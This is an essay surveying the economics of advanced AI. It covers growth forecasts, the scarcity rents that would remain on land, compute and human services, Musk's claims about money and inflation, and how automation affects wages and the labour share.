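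Some economists doubt that AI will increase output greatly. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) quotes the view that it is "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from the way current models are meant to work. It contrasts this with the view of the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who sees the potential for massive productivity gains.

Moll and Imas are optimistic about the technology but think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They argue it would require automation to spread quickly through the whole economy and AI to speed up research explosively. People would also have to keep spending heavily on the things machines make, firms would need enough buyers to justify investing, and AI-driven cyberattacks would have to leave most of the gain intact. They also suggest picturing the income that a growth rate implies. At 16.6% a year, people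 would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. Repeating the entire rise in American output per person since 1930 would take less than 14 years. They have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

Leaders of AI companies expect faster growth. Moll and Imas report that Amodei has suggested 10–15% a year. In January 2026, FAI quoted Musk as forecasting double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and possibly triple-digit growth within about five years.

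Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds to widespread automation this century followed by explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek describe the same figure as the chance of explosive growth if AGI arrives this century. On their reading, the overall chance would be lower, because AGI might not arrive.

### What the statistics show so far

AI's effect is clear in American investment figures but hard to detect in productivity. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, found that businesses were adopting AI quickly, though most used it lightly or not at all. Its effect on economy-wide productivity appeared small. Productivity growth had picked up in recent years, but probably for reasons that predated the spread of generative AI. A Federal Reserve (2026) note published in July likewise found limited signs of a broad transformation in output and jobs.

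In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives, who reported larger productivity gains from AI than were measured at their firms. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. So far, this is weak support for the idea that AI will make existing goods cheap.

The lag may be temporary. Fortune (2026) quotes researchers at the San Francisco Fed who compare the present with the mid-1990s, when the internet boom had yet to show up in the data. American output per hour grew about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half the rate of 1995–2004, according to EIG, a think tank. A repeat of the internet boom would therefore be an improvement on the 2010s, but far from explosive growth.

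A large gain in programmers' productivity can add little to total output. Mukherjee describes a study by Alex Blumenfeld, Jonathon Hazell and two other economists, who compared the share prices of firms that spend different amounts on programmers' pay. They inferred that, between November 2022 and December 2025, AI raised the value investors placed on software engineers' productivity by as much as a permanent 32.6% increase in that productivity would. If software engineering has a weight of 2% in the economy and the elasticity is 0.5, a productivity gain of that size adds about 0.5% to total output.

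The evidence so far fits the weak-links model best, but we can infer little from it about the distant future. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, when machines improve at the historical pace, the path that ends in explosive growth looks the same for 75 years as the one where some tasks always need people. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument applies only once AI can replace people in most kinds of work. The evidence does count against GATE's default settings and against Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario, which begins with growth of 4.2% a year.

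FAI offers a rough test for the next few years, using a simple statistical model of American growth since late 2020. A single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10% would fall far outside the normal range and would be strong evidence of a change, unless the economy was recovering from a crisis. A quarter at 5% would be only weak evidence.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP adds up goods and services at the prices people pay, so it can miss benefits that cost nothing. Suppose someone who used to pay a translator £50 now gets the same translation from a free AI service and spends the £50 on dinner. She has both the translation and the dinner, but if the statistics leave out the free translation, they count only a £50 dinner in place of a £50 translation.

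Free services can make productivity look worse. *We don't believe the productivity numbers about AI*, from the Adam Smith Institute, a British think tank, gives the example of free calls on WhatsApp and Messenger, which have a few hundred engineers behind them. The statistics count the engineers' hours but no sales of phone calls, although billions of people can use the service.

There is no agreed way to value what GDP misses. The futurist Ray Kurzweil argues that GDP hides much of the progress in computing, and FAI discusses an estimate he cites in support. The estimate values the time Americans spent on Facebook at the minimum wage, which gives a benefit of about $230 billion a year, compared with $8 billion in revenue. FAI doubts that academic or government economists take this method seriously. An hour of scrolling may be worth much less to someone than an hour's pay, particularly if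 she could not have worked during that hour.

AI adds to the difficulty. The United States' national accounts have no separate line for it, so Highfill and Samuels (2026) had to estimate its effects indirectly in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. Their main model links AI to higher productivity. In the NBER volume, the economists Coyle and Poquiz argue that GDP also misses improvements in quality when services become more personal. If an AI tutor adapts its lessons to each pupil but costs the same as a worse one, the pupils may learn more without any change in recorded output.

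These gaps mean that many digital services could become nearly free while GDP grew slowly. But people pay for houses, meals and most physical goods, so if robots began producing several times as many of these, most of the increase would appear in GDP.

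## What would stay scarce

Robots can increase the supply of anything that depends mainly on work, but not the supply of coastal land in Cornwall or first places in a race. When more people want something whose supply is fixed, its owner can charge more without making or improving anything. Economists call this extra income a scarcity rent. If people spend most of their money on scarcity rents, they may not feel that they live in abundance, even if food and clothes cost very little.

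### Land, minerals and energy

Land is finite, but most buyers care more about location than area. A plot in central London costs more than one in the Highlands because of the jobs, shops and people around it. Planning laws also limit how many homes a plot can hold. Technology could ease these limits somewhat. Robots could build taller blocks more cheaply where the law permits them, and driverless cars would make long commutes easier by letting passengers sleep. More people could then live within reach of the city, but homes overlooking Hyde Park would still be scarce.

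Minerals and energy sometimes run short because opening a copper mine or connecting a power station to the grid can take years. Given longer, people often find substitutes. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives examples in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Energy users moved from animals to coal, oil, gas and solar power, and farmers learned to grow food on less land. Mining makes up only 1.2% of American GDP.

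Some limits exist because people choose to impose them. Donald Hirsch, a British social policy consultant, considers a permanent cap on carbon emissions in *Note Biografiche*. The cap would make the right to emit carbon scarce by law, however much coal remained underground, until cleaner technology removed the need to emit. A patent can likewise make a drug scarce even when it costs pennies to produce.

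### Rank, rivalry and attention

More production cannot give everyone a positional good, because people value it for its rank or exclusivity. Fred Hirsch coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but used it more broadly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that Hirsch meant any scarce good whose supply can't be expanded much without a loss of quality, at least for some years. One of Hirsch's examples is access to the seashore, which a swimmer could enjoy just as much if everyone had it, unlike the position of top executive.

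As people grow richer, more of them compete for the same places. In Hirsch's account, families move to a suburb to be near open country, and then a newer suburb is built between them and the fields. If planning rules keep newcomers out, the houses go to the highest bidders. When more graduates apply for the same senior posts, employers ask for further degrees, so applicants study longer for jobs that their parents got with less education.

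AI may do little to ease this competition. Donald Hirsch recalls that when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put its course materials online for free, it stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education. Even if an AI tutor could teach everyone as well as MIT does, the number of MIT degrees would still be limited. The teaching would still be valuable, since education also makes people more productive.

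The limit on positional goods is social, so it depends on what people care about. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods have a limited supply but thinks Hirsch developed the idea in a needlessly gloomy way. People can invent new kinds of rank. A town has only one best chess player, but it can also have a best baker and a best gardener, and people with more free time might take more of these contests seriously.

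Other contests are harder to avoid. If AI makes legal work a hundred times cheaper, both sides in a lawsuit can buy a hundred times as much of it, and neither may be more likely to win. Trammell calls goods like this "contest goods" and also counts weapons, cybersecurity and marketing as examples. He suggests that once lawyers have examined all the evidence, more work may hardly change the verdict, so spending on law would eventually shrink as a share of the economy. But if the side with more robots almost always won a war, each country would try to match the other's forces, and military spending could take a growing share of even a very rich economy. Better weapons would not end this competition, though a treaty might.

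People's attention is limited because they have to sleep and eventually die. Medicine could ease this limit by letting them sleep less or live longer. An economy that freed people from work would also give them more free hours, but better entertainment would compete for those hours. Trammell says he would pay not to watch most films, including most of those he would somewhat enjoy, because watching one takes time from something better.

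### A household with cheap goods and expensive land

Suppose every household has £100 to spend each week, and spends £70 on goods that machines could make and £30 on land, as part of its rent. The goods then become 99% cheaper, while incomes stay the same. The households cannot all have more land, so they bid against each other with the money they save on goods until land takes £80 of every £100. Each household's plot now costs about 2.7 times as much as before.

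The other £20 buys goods that would once have cost £2,000, about 29 times as many as the household used to have. But its old basket of goods and land is only about 19% cheaper, because the goods now cost 70p and the land costs £80.

The 19% figure understates the gain because it leaves out the extra goods. At the old prices, the household's new basket would have cost £2,030. How much better off the household is depends on how well extra goods make up for a lack of extra land. The numbers in this example imply an elasticity of substitution between goods and land of about 0.6. A household with those tastes would find the change about as good as having 4.4 times as much of everything, including land. Even unlimited free goods would be only about as good as having six times as much of everything.

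This household lives in abundance, but whether it has reached post-scarcity depends on the definition. It still faces trade-offs, and its largest expense is far from free, so a young couple looking for their first home might not call this the end of scarcity. If the household's home was adequate to begin with, its material needs are met, but only while its income lasts. If it lost half its income while its neighbours kept theirs, it could not afford its old plot even if it bought nothing else.

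### When automation raises rents

The rise in land's share to 80% was an assumption. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, uses a model to work out when cheaper goods push rents up. People in the model want an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a general resource that they can use directly or feed into machines. The economy has *M* units of the resource, and machines turn each unit into *A* units of the automated good. Competition brings the automated good's price down to its cost, *q* = 1/*A*.

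If people buy *X* units of the good, making them takes *qX* of the resource and leaves *M* − *qX* for direct use. Song assumes that people always spend *k* times as much on land as on the resource they use directly. Total land rent is therefore

*k*(*M* − *qX*)

Since *M* and *k* stay the same, automation raises rent only if it lowers *qX*, total spending on the automated good. A lower price does not guarantee that, because people may respond by buying much more of the good, which economists call rebound.

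For example, suppose *M* is 100, *k* is 1, and people spend 70 on the automated good, so rent is 30. Machines then become 100 times as productive. If people buy about 29 times as much of the good, they spend 20 on it and rent rises to 80, as it did for the household. If they buy 100 times as much, they still spend 70 and rent stays at 30. If they buy 120 times as much, they spend 84 and rent falls to 16.

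The strength of the rebound depends on how quickly people tire of the good. When everyone has the same tastes and wealth, rent rises if having 1% more of the good lowers the value of the next unit by more than 1%, and falls if the value drops by less than that. More food would probably raise rents, because few people want a second dinner. More medicine that adds healthy years to life might lower them, because people could keep wanting more of it for a very long time.

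Song simulated a 100,000-fold rise in machine productivity. When each extra 1% of the good lowered the next unit's value by 1.8%, the price of land rose from about 2.8 to 9.9. When it lowered the value by only 0.6%, the price fell from about 3.8 to almost nothing. The inputs were invented, so the results illustrate how the mechanism works but can't be used to forecast real land prices.

Altman's prediction that land may become much more expensive therefore also depends on people not wanting too much more of what machines make. The model leaves out the possibility that high rents might lead to more building, which would hold prices down, and that competition for status could keep people bidding for the best addresses. Song says the theory would be wrong if rents rose systematically as people spent more on automated goods while the land supply and total resources stayed the same.

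### Whether computing power stays expensive

Chips, chip factories and power stations take time to build, so computing power is physically limited in the short run. Song shows that even a permanently fixed stock of computers might not earn its owners a lasting rent. In one simulation, people want only a fixed amount of the computers' output, and the owners receive 35% of what people spend on it. As the technology improves, people spend less on that output, and the rent falls from about 64 to almost zero. In another simulation, people always want more than the computers can deliver. Buyers bid up the price of access, and the rent rises from about 446 to 607 in an economy with 1,000 units of the general resource.

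The market in 2026 has looked more like the simulation in which demand exceeds capacity. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* links a 40% rise in the cost of renting Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, to surging demand for AI models. By October the newer H200 cost 160% more to rent than in January, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive. The pressure may have eased a little since then. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that contract prices for two of the newest chips, the B300 and GB300, fell 10% in November, though Musk said that large, well-connected blocks of chips were still getting more expensive.

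A shortage of a year or so does not prove that computing will stay scarce. Charles Jones found that computing's share of the economy has shrunk over the past few decades, even as manufacturers increased the number of transistors in the world at least a trillion-fold. His finding came up in Patel's June 2026 interview with Trammell and Alex Imas. Trammell offered a pessimistic reading of Moore's law, in which the value of a computation halves every 18 months because people are running out of uses for it. Patel thought AI might reverse this, since a smarter model can do more valuable work on the same chip. Computing will keep earning high rents only if people find new uses for it faster than manufacturers and programmers expand what it can do.

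### Services that people want from people

Robots cannot add to the supply of human time, and some buyers may insist on a human even when a robot could do the work equally well. Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, predicts in *What will be scarce?* that this preference will lead people in rich countries to spend a growing share of their money in a "relational sector". This sector would consist of goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality, handmade goods and live performance.

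The historical model is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. As food became cheaper, spending moved to manufactured goods and then to services. Imas cites an estimate by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain more than three-quarters of such shifts and changes in relative prices explain the rest. Rich people already spend a larger share of their budgets on things that involve human contact. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the gap was much larger for things like eating out, entertainment and education.

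Imas also thinks that people want some things more when others cannot have them, a desire that producing more cannot satisfy. He and Kristof Madarasz found in experiments that people offered roughly twice as much for a product after learning that the researchers would exclude some participants at random. In another experiment, which he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print by a human artist, but 21% to one that involved AI.

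The prints support part of the argument, but art buyers care unusually strongly about who made a picture, and exclusivity is rarely why parents want a childminder. Starbucks, Imas's main business example, is also hard to interpret. The company reversed some of its automation and hired more baristas after deciding that customers wanted hospitality. But it also brought back ceramic cups and comfortable seats, so the baristas may not account for all of the improvement.

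Trammell agrees that a mild preference for human services could, in principle, come to dominate spending. In his example, machine-made goods *K* and human services *L* give a person a benefit of

*u* = 10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*))

Human services can add at most 1 to this total, while machine-made goods can add up to 10. But extra machine-made goods eventually add almost nothing, so their price falls. If *L* stays at 1 and prices match the value of one more unit, human services account for 15% of spending when *K* is 2.5, 52% when it is 5, and 99% when it is 10.

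Trammell doubts this will happen, because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend everything else on singers. Singers still receive almost none of the world's spending today, because people also want cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, although no other company can make real Coke. AI could invent alternatives to human services much faster than people invented alternatives to Coke. Human services also take the customer's time, so people might turn down even a free concert if a machine offered a much better evening.

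In the comments under the essay, Imas replied that singers are the wrong comparison. A doctor's work includes filling in insurance forms, which patients would leave to a machine, but many might still pay for a human to explain a diagnosis. Imas also argued that today's rich, unlike the medieval rich, can choose between handmade and mass-produced goods, and they still spend heavily on human services. Trammell answered that they can choose only from what exists now. Today's middle class may spend a smaller share on human performers and craftsmen than the medieval rich did, despite being wealthier, because so many new goods have appeared since.

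Trammell seems right that we can't tell from billionaires' spending how people would choose among goods that nobody has invented. Imas argues more convincingly that the relational sector is much broader than entertainment. Nearly 50 million Americans work in the sectors he has in mind, but many of them have those jobs because no machine can yet do the work. To find out how many would keep their jobs because customers prefer a human, researchers would have to measure how much extra customers would pay for one when a machine was just as good. Imas told Patel that economists lack these data.

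The answer could also change over time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that proof of human involvement will become a luxury status symbol, with cryptography certifying that a real person took part. But people who grow up with AI therapists may come to prefer them. If they do not, and most people consider care from another human a need, no economy can meet everyone's needs without a lot of human work.

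## What money and prices would do

The household in the last example could buy its old basket of goods for 70p but still spent its full £100 a week. Elon Musk expects a bigger change, in which money stops being important.

### Musk's forecasts

In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (23 July 2026), Musk predicted that "Money won't matter in 2036". He reasoned that people want money only for goods and services, and that AI and robots will provide more of both than anyone could consume. He accepted that people will need money until then, and that a world war or a pandemic could upset the forecast.

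In March he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that future AI would not use human currency and would care only about "power and mass". In June he wrote that "Mass and energy will take the place of dollars", according to Business Today's *Could AI make money irrelevant?* (2026).

A third forecast concerns the years before 2036. On 17 April Musk called for the American government to send everyone cheques for a "universal HIGH INCOME" as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. In a post quoted in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, he argued that the payments would not cause inflation because output would grow far faster than the money supply. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* reported that by June he was warning that "we will desperately be fighting deflation", or falling prices.

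The Mises Institute's *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?* asks why cheques would matter if money does not. It suggests Musk wants them only for the transition, which fits his remark that people will need money until 2036. But deflation would make each dollar worth more, not worthless. If a loaf fell from $2 to 2 cents, a dollar would buy fifty loaves instead of half of one, though someone with plenty of bread might care less about getting another loaf.

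### The jobs of money

Money has three main uses. It is a means of payment, so a baker who wants shoes does not have to find a cobbler who wants bread. It is a unit of account, which lets people state prices and debts in the same terms. It is a store of value, so someone can work this year and spend the earnings ten years later.

In 2022, Musk similarly called money a database for exchanging services, both now and over time, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk on real economy*. By November 2025 he had narrowed this to "a database for labor allocation", quoted in Royle's *Bad luck, six-figure earners* (2025). Robots could make money unnecessary if it only allocated labour, but people also use it to compete for things that nobody can make more of. Royle asks who would get the larger home in the better location if money disappeared.

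Some payments would disappear as goods became cheaper. Charging a customer takes a till, a card fee and time, so a seller may stop charging when the price falls below the cost of collecting it. Cafés already give away tap water and sugar. A shop might do the same with shirts if robots made them for a penny each. But owners of scarce things, such as flats overlooking Hyde Park, would still charge for them.

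Cheap goods do not remove the need for a unit of account. A builder choosing between copper and aluminium wiring still has to compare their costs. Mass and energy would be poor measures of value, since two identical flats take the same energy and materials to build even if only one has a view of the park. People could still quote prices in kilowatt-hours, with the flat by the park costing ten million and an identical one in a small town costing one million. The kilowatt-hour would then be the unit of account, as the pound is now.

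AI systems with different owners would still need exchange rates to trade. If one had spare electricity and another had spare metal, they would need to agree on how much metal to trade for each kilowatt-hour. A single AI that controlled everything would have no one to trade with, but it would still have to compare one use of its electricity with another.

Musk thinks people will no longer need a store of value. "Saving money for the distant future is pointless", he wrote in a post on 29 October 2026, reported in NDTV's *Elon Musk With $868 Billion Net Worth Says Saving Money For Future*. Cheap goods would let a pensioner live on less, but she might still have to pay for land or human care. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future*, the pensions economist Olivia Mitchell accepts that AI could raise productivity and cut costs, but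 says a secure retirement would still depend heavily on people's own savings.

People who stop saving for retirement because they expect everything to become cheap could be poor for decades if they are wrong, while those who save unnecessarily miss only a few holidays. Even someone who thinks Musk is probably right therefore has a good reason to keep saving.

### Whether an AI could plan without prices

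Prices show people what is scarce. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek imagined that tin had become scarcer somewhere in the world. The price goes up, and people who use tin cut back without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

Hayek was joining an argument about socialism that Ludwig von Mises had begun in 1920 with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. Mises asked how a state that owned all the factories and mines could decide whether to build a railway. The railway would save labour and fuel but use iron and machinery. If nobody bought or sold iron and machinery, they would have no market prices, so the planners could not add up the costs and compare them with the benefits.

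The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find prices by trial and error. They would announce a price for iron and tell factory managers to treat it as fixed. The planners would then raise the price if iron ran short and lower it if iron piled up. In his 1967 essay *The Computer and the Market*, Lange suggested that a computer could solve the equations for all the prices in less than a second.

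A very capable AI would be much better at this than the computers of the 1960s, but good planning would still involve prices. Suppose an AI has 100 units of electricity to divide between a hospital and a desalination plant. If the hospital gets *x* units and the plant gets *y*, the total benefit is

16√*x* + 12√*y*

The best plan gives the hospital 64 units and the plant 36. At that point, a small extra amount of electricity adds benefit at a rate of 1 per unit in either place. Economists call this rate a shadow price. The AI should reject any new use of electricity that adds less than 1 per unit. If the supply of electricity quadrupled, the shadow price would fall to 0.5. It would reach zero only if neither the hospital nor the plant had any use for more. So nobody would have to pay for electricity, but the AI would still need something like a price to plan well.

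It would also have to find the numbers 16 and 12. Hayek argued that such knowledge is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing. A foreman may know that a certain machine runs badly in damp weather but have never told anyone. An AI with sensors in every factory could collect a lot of this information.

People's wants are harder to measure. If electricity is free and the AI asks the hospital's manager how much she needs, she has good reason to exaggerate, and so does the manager of the desalination plant. Prices discourage this because anyone who asks for more has to give up something else. An AI might try to infer what people want by watching them, but they could change their behaviour once they knew it affected their share. Even an AI that knew exactly what everyone wanted would need a rule for weighing one person's wants against another's, and more computing power cannot supply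 that rule.

The Mises Institute says complex production could not build up capital in any meaningful way without money. This claim seems too strong if an AI can calculate good shadow prices. Large companies already move parts between departments without selling them, although their managers can look up what the parts would cost elsewhere. An AI that planned the whole economy would have no outside prices to check against, so its mistakes might be harder to spot.

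### Queues, quotas and credits

Suppose robots can build as many flats as people want, but only 100 can overlook a certain park, and 1,000 households want to live in those. The city could make people queue, which favours those with the most free time and wastes the hours they spend waiting. Or it could give every household an equal quota of about five weeks a year. That is fair in one sense, but a family that loves the view gets no more of it than a family that hardly cares about it.

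Credits would let people show how much they want something scarce. A city could give each household 100 credits a year to spend on flats overlooking a park, concert seats or computing time. People who cared most about the view would bid more for the flats and have fewer credits left for concerts. Because every household would get the same number, the rich would have no advantage.

Prices have proved useful even among charities that give food away. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017), by the economist Canice Prendergast, describes how Feeding America, a network of American food banks, adopted them. The network used to offer donated food to each food bank in turn. In 2005 it began giving them an invented currency, called shares, to bid for truckloads. A food bank that already had plenty of potatoes could then save its shares for cereal.

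Whether credits are money depends on what people can do with them. A credit for ten hours of computing is a ration coupon if it expires in a month and only its owner can use it. It is money if the owner can save it, sell it and pay rent with it. Feeding America's shares are in between, because they can only buy food within one network. A government could ban trading in credits, but people who had spare computing time and badly wanted a park flat would look for ways around the ban.

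If every shop accepted a certificate for 1,000 kilowatt-hours, it would be a banknote backed by electricity, but it might not hold its value for long. When the podcaster Nikhil Kamath suggested that free, abundant energy could not store wealth, Musk agreed, according to washi4's notes on the conversation.

### Whether large payments would cause inflation

Musk told The Economist that inflation is simply "the ratio of money to goods and services". Economists use an equation with one more term:

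*MV* = *PY*

*M* is the amount of money in the economy, and *Y* is real output, the quantity of goods and services produced in a year. *P* is their average price. *V*, the velocity of money, is the number of times a year that people spend the average pound on that output. Both sides of *MV* = *PY* equal total spending on output, so the equation is true by definition. Forecasting prices with it requires an assumption about *V*.

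If *V* stays fixed while the money supply grows by 30% and output grows by 5%, prices rise by about 24%, because 1.30/1.05 is about 1.24. If output also grows by 30%, prices stay level. Musk is therefore right that a government could create a lot of money without causing inflation if output grew fast enough.

In March Musk told Diamandis that the economy would be ten times as large in ten years, which means growth of about 26% a year. The money supply could then grow by 26% a year without raising prices. If output grew by 5% instead, at the top of Moll and Imas's baseline, the money supply could grow by only 5%. Suppose a country has a money supply equal to a year's output, at $100,000 per person. At Musk's growth rate, its government could create $26,000 per person and pay it out in the first year without raising prices. If it paid out that much and output grew by only 5%, prices would rise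 by 20%.

Velocity (*V*) can change too. The Mises Institute objects that Musk ignores how much money people choose to hold. People who expect prices to fall may hold on to their money, which lowers *V* and pushes prices down further. But if they expect money to be useless by 2036, they may hurry to spend it, which raises *V*. A 10% rise in *V* would raise prices by 10% even if money and output grew at the same rate. So persuading the public that money will soon stop mattering could cause some of the inflation that Musk says will not happen.

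The equation also leaves out sales of land and existing homes, because nobody produced them that year. If people used their cheques to bid against each other for houses, house prices could rise sharply while *P* stayed level.

Large payments are less inflationary when the government funds them with taxes than when it creates the money. Suppose the government takes £100 from someone who would have spent £40 of it, and gives it to someone who spends £90. Total spending rises by £50. If the government creates the £100 instead, spending rises by £90, because nobody else has to spend less. The new money also stays in the economy, where people can spend it again.

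Karl Widerquist, who has argued for a universal basic income for decades, accepts in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* that output could outgrow the money supply, but calls it "naïve" to rely on that year after year. He argues that at some point the government would probably have to tax wealthier people so that they spent less. Sanjeev Sanyal, an economic adviser to India's prime minister, has suggested that a universal high income would bankrupt any country that tried it, according to Moneywise. But a government that pays in its own currency can always create enough money to cover the payments, so the greater danger is that the payments would buy less and less.

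### What falling prices do to debts and savings

In November 2025, Musk guessed that output could start to outgrow the money supply within three years. He said prices would then fall, interest rates would go to zero, and America's national debt of more than $38 trillion would become a smaller problem (Pringle, 2025). But deflation makes debts heavier in real terms (Fortune, 2026).

Suppose output grows by 25% while total spending stays the same, so prices fall by 20%. A debt of £100,000 now represents 25% more goods than before. But average real income has also risen by 25%, and average income in pounds has not changed, so the average borrower can repay the debt as easily as before. If prices had stayed level, her income in pounds would have risen by 25%, and the repayments would have taken a smaller share of it. The lender gets that benefit instead. A borrower who has lost her job to AI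 is much worse off, because she owes the same amount and has no wage to repay it with.

Savers gain from deflation. After prices fall by 20%, £10,000 in cash buys what £12,500 used to buy. If Musk is right about deflation, the years before 2036 would be an unusually good time to have savings.

Central banks usually encourage spending by cutting interest rates, but they cannot cut them far below zero, because people would rather hold cash than pay a bank to look after their money. With prices falling by 20% a year, even an interest-free loan has a real cost of 25% a year. A firm might still borrow to buy robots that earned back their price in a year, but a family might put off buying a sofa. The Miami Herald warns that such delays can leave an economy with too little spending. The effect has limits, since people still buy computers when they expect better and cheaper ones next year.

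Rapid growth does not have to cause deflation, however. Musk argues that "you simply won't be able to increase the money supply as fast" as output, but it is hard to see why not, since he also says that governments can create money by changing a database. If output grew by 30% and a central bank wanted 2% inflation, it would need about 33% more money, assuming velocity stayed the same. Sending everyone a cheque would be one of the simplest ways to put that money into circulation. Very fast growth would therefore strengthen the case for Musk's cheques, but whether deflation lasted would depend largely on policy. Pringle finds that other commentators generally expect AI to slow the rise in prices rather than reverse it.

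### How much of Musk's forecast could come true

Fredrik N.G. Andersson, an economist at Lund University, thinks Musk's idea deserves to be taken seriously. *Kan AI utmana pengars betydelse?* (Gudmundsson, 2026) reports Andersson's view that money is largely a response to scarcity, so people would need it less if technology greatly reduced scarcity. He doubts this could happen in ten years. He also expects some things to remain scarce, and says someone will always have to decide who gets them. The Daily Economy's *Even Elon’s Techno-Utopia Won’t Make Money Meaningless* argues that Musk's vision would require near-total automation around the world, very broad redistribution and stable political institutions, all within twenty years.

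Fortune (2026) reported in July that Daron Acemoglu, as a test, had invited Musk to pledge his fortune of about $1 trillion to charity by 2036, when, on Musk's forecast, the money would not matter. Musk answered, "I am actually going to do something along these lines" (Althouse, 2026, *If money won't matter in 2036, why don't you pledge to donate*). Refusing would not have proved that he doubts his forecast. Most of his wealth is in shares, and he told The Economist that their main benefit to him is control over his companies. Someone could want to keep that control even if food and housing were free. Control of SpaceX is scarce because two people who disagree about the company's future cannot both have it.

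Musk's case is strongest if he means that money will matter little for daily needs, even if people still use it to compete for scarce assets. The household that could buy its old basket of goods for 70p would have no more need to budget for food than most people in rich cities have for tap water. Governments could also provide many services free, as Britain already does with doctors' appointments, although the health service still has to pay the doctors.

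Musk came close to this position in 2022, when he said that scarcity would lose its significance except where people created it artificially, as with unique works of art. But the scarcity of land in central London is not entirely artificial, and a home is a daily need. Money could fade from daily life only if everyone could get a decent home somewhere without outbidding anyone else. People who wanted a flat by the park would still need money, or credits that worked in much the same way.

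## Wages and the demand for human work

Most people need a wage to buy even cheap goods. The question of what AI will do to work can mean three things, which can have different answers: whether the average wage will fall, whether workers will get a smaller share of national income, or whether fewer people will have jobs.

The average wage equals the labour share times output per worker. If each worker produces £100,000 a year and the labour share is 60%, the average wage is £60,000. If machines double output per worker and the labour share falls to 40%, the average wage rises to £80,000. The labour share and output per worker don't determine how many people have jobs. When employers need less labour, wages may fall far enough that nearly everyone who wants work still has it. If minimum wages or contracts stop pay from falling, employers may cut jobs instead. The average wage can rise when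 the lowest-paid workers lose their jobs, because they no longer count towards it.

### When wages rise and the labour share falls

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, works out when AI raises wages and when it lowers the labour share. In the model, output is

*Y* = *K*^α × [*H*^ρ + (φ*a*)^ρ]^((1 − α)/ρ)

*K* is physical capital, such as buildings and ordinary machines, and α is its weight in production. *H* is hours of human work, *a* is the amount of AI capital, and φ is its productivity. The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between people and AI. The higher σ is, the more easily firms can replace people with AI.

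More AI pushes wages up by raising output per worker, but pushes them down by taking over some of what people do. Let *s* be AI's share of the income that people and AI earn between them. With physical capital and hours of work held fixed, 1% more AI changes the wage by (1 − α − ρ)*s* per cent and the labour share by −ρ*s* per cent. The labour share therefore falls if σ is above 1, but the wage falls only if σ is above 1/α, which is about 3 at Yango's value of 0.33 for α. If σ is between 1 and about 3, wages rise while the labour share falls.

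The table applies these formulas to a 10% increase in AI when *s* is 20.6%. The middle row is Yango's main case.

| Elasticity σ | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.38% | +3.44% | +2.06% |
| 2 | +1.38% | +0.35% | −1.03% |
| 5 | +1.38% | −0.27% | −1.65% |

Yango considers an elasticity above 3 implausible, because most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour lie between about 0.4 and 1.3. But those estimates are for capital in general, and Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce. Past elasticities were low partly because machines such as lorries need people to operate them. AI that can do a whole job by itself could push the elasticity far above past estimates.

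Even then, wages might not fall. When AI is a perfect substitute for people, the wage in this model depends on physical capital per worker, counting both human and AI workers, so it stays level if buildings and machines increase as fast as the AI does.

### What past automation did to wages

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labour share has usually been good for wages. They prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. A larger share gives workers more of what the economy produces, but an economy that relies more on labour may produce less. When the share is above the level that maximises wages, automation that lowers it raises the average wage.

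Autor and Kausik then applied a standard production function to data from the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and nine other European countries, and concluded that the labour share was above the best level in all twelve. In America the share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. They estimate that its decline accounted for about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. Better technology and more capital per worker explain most of the rest. In the other eleven countries the labour share rose slightly after 1995, which by their estimate held wage growth back by about 6%.

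These estimates are less secure than the theorem. Their formula includes the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so the result depends on the unit used to measure capital. With capital measured in dollars, a 1% fall in the American labour share raises wages by 2.4%. If the unit were large enough that capital per hour equalled 1 in a given year, the logarithm would be zero and the same formula would show wages falling by 1% that year. The estimates also depend on the assumption that new technology or more capital caused the labour share to fall. If firms gained market power instead, they could have taken a larger share by paying workers less.

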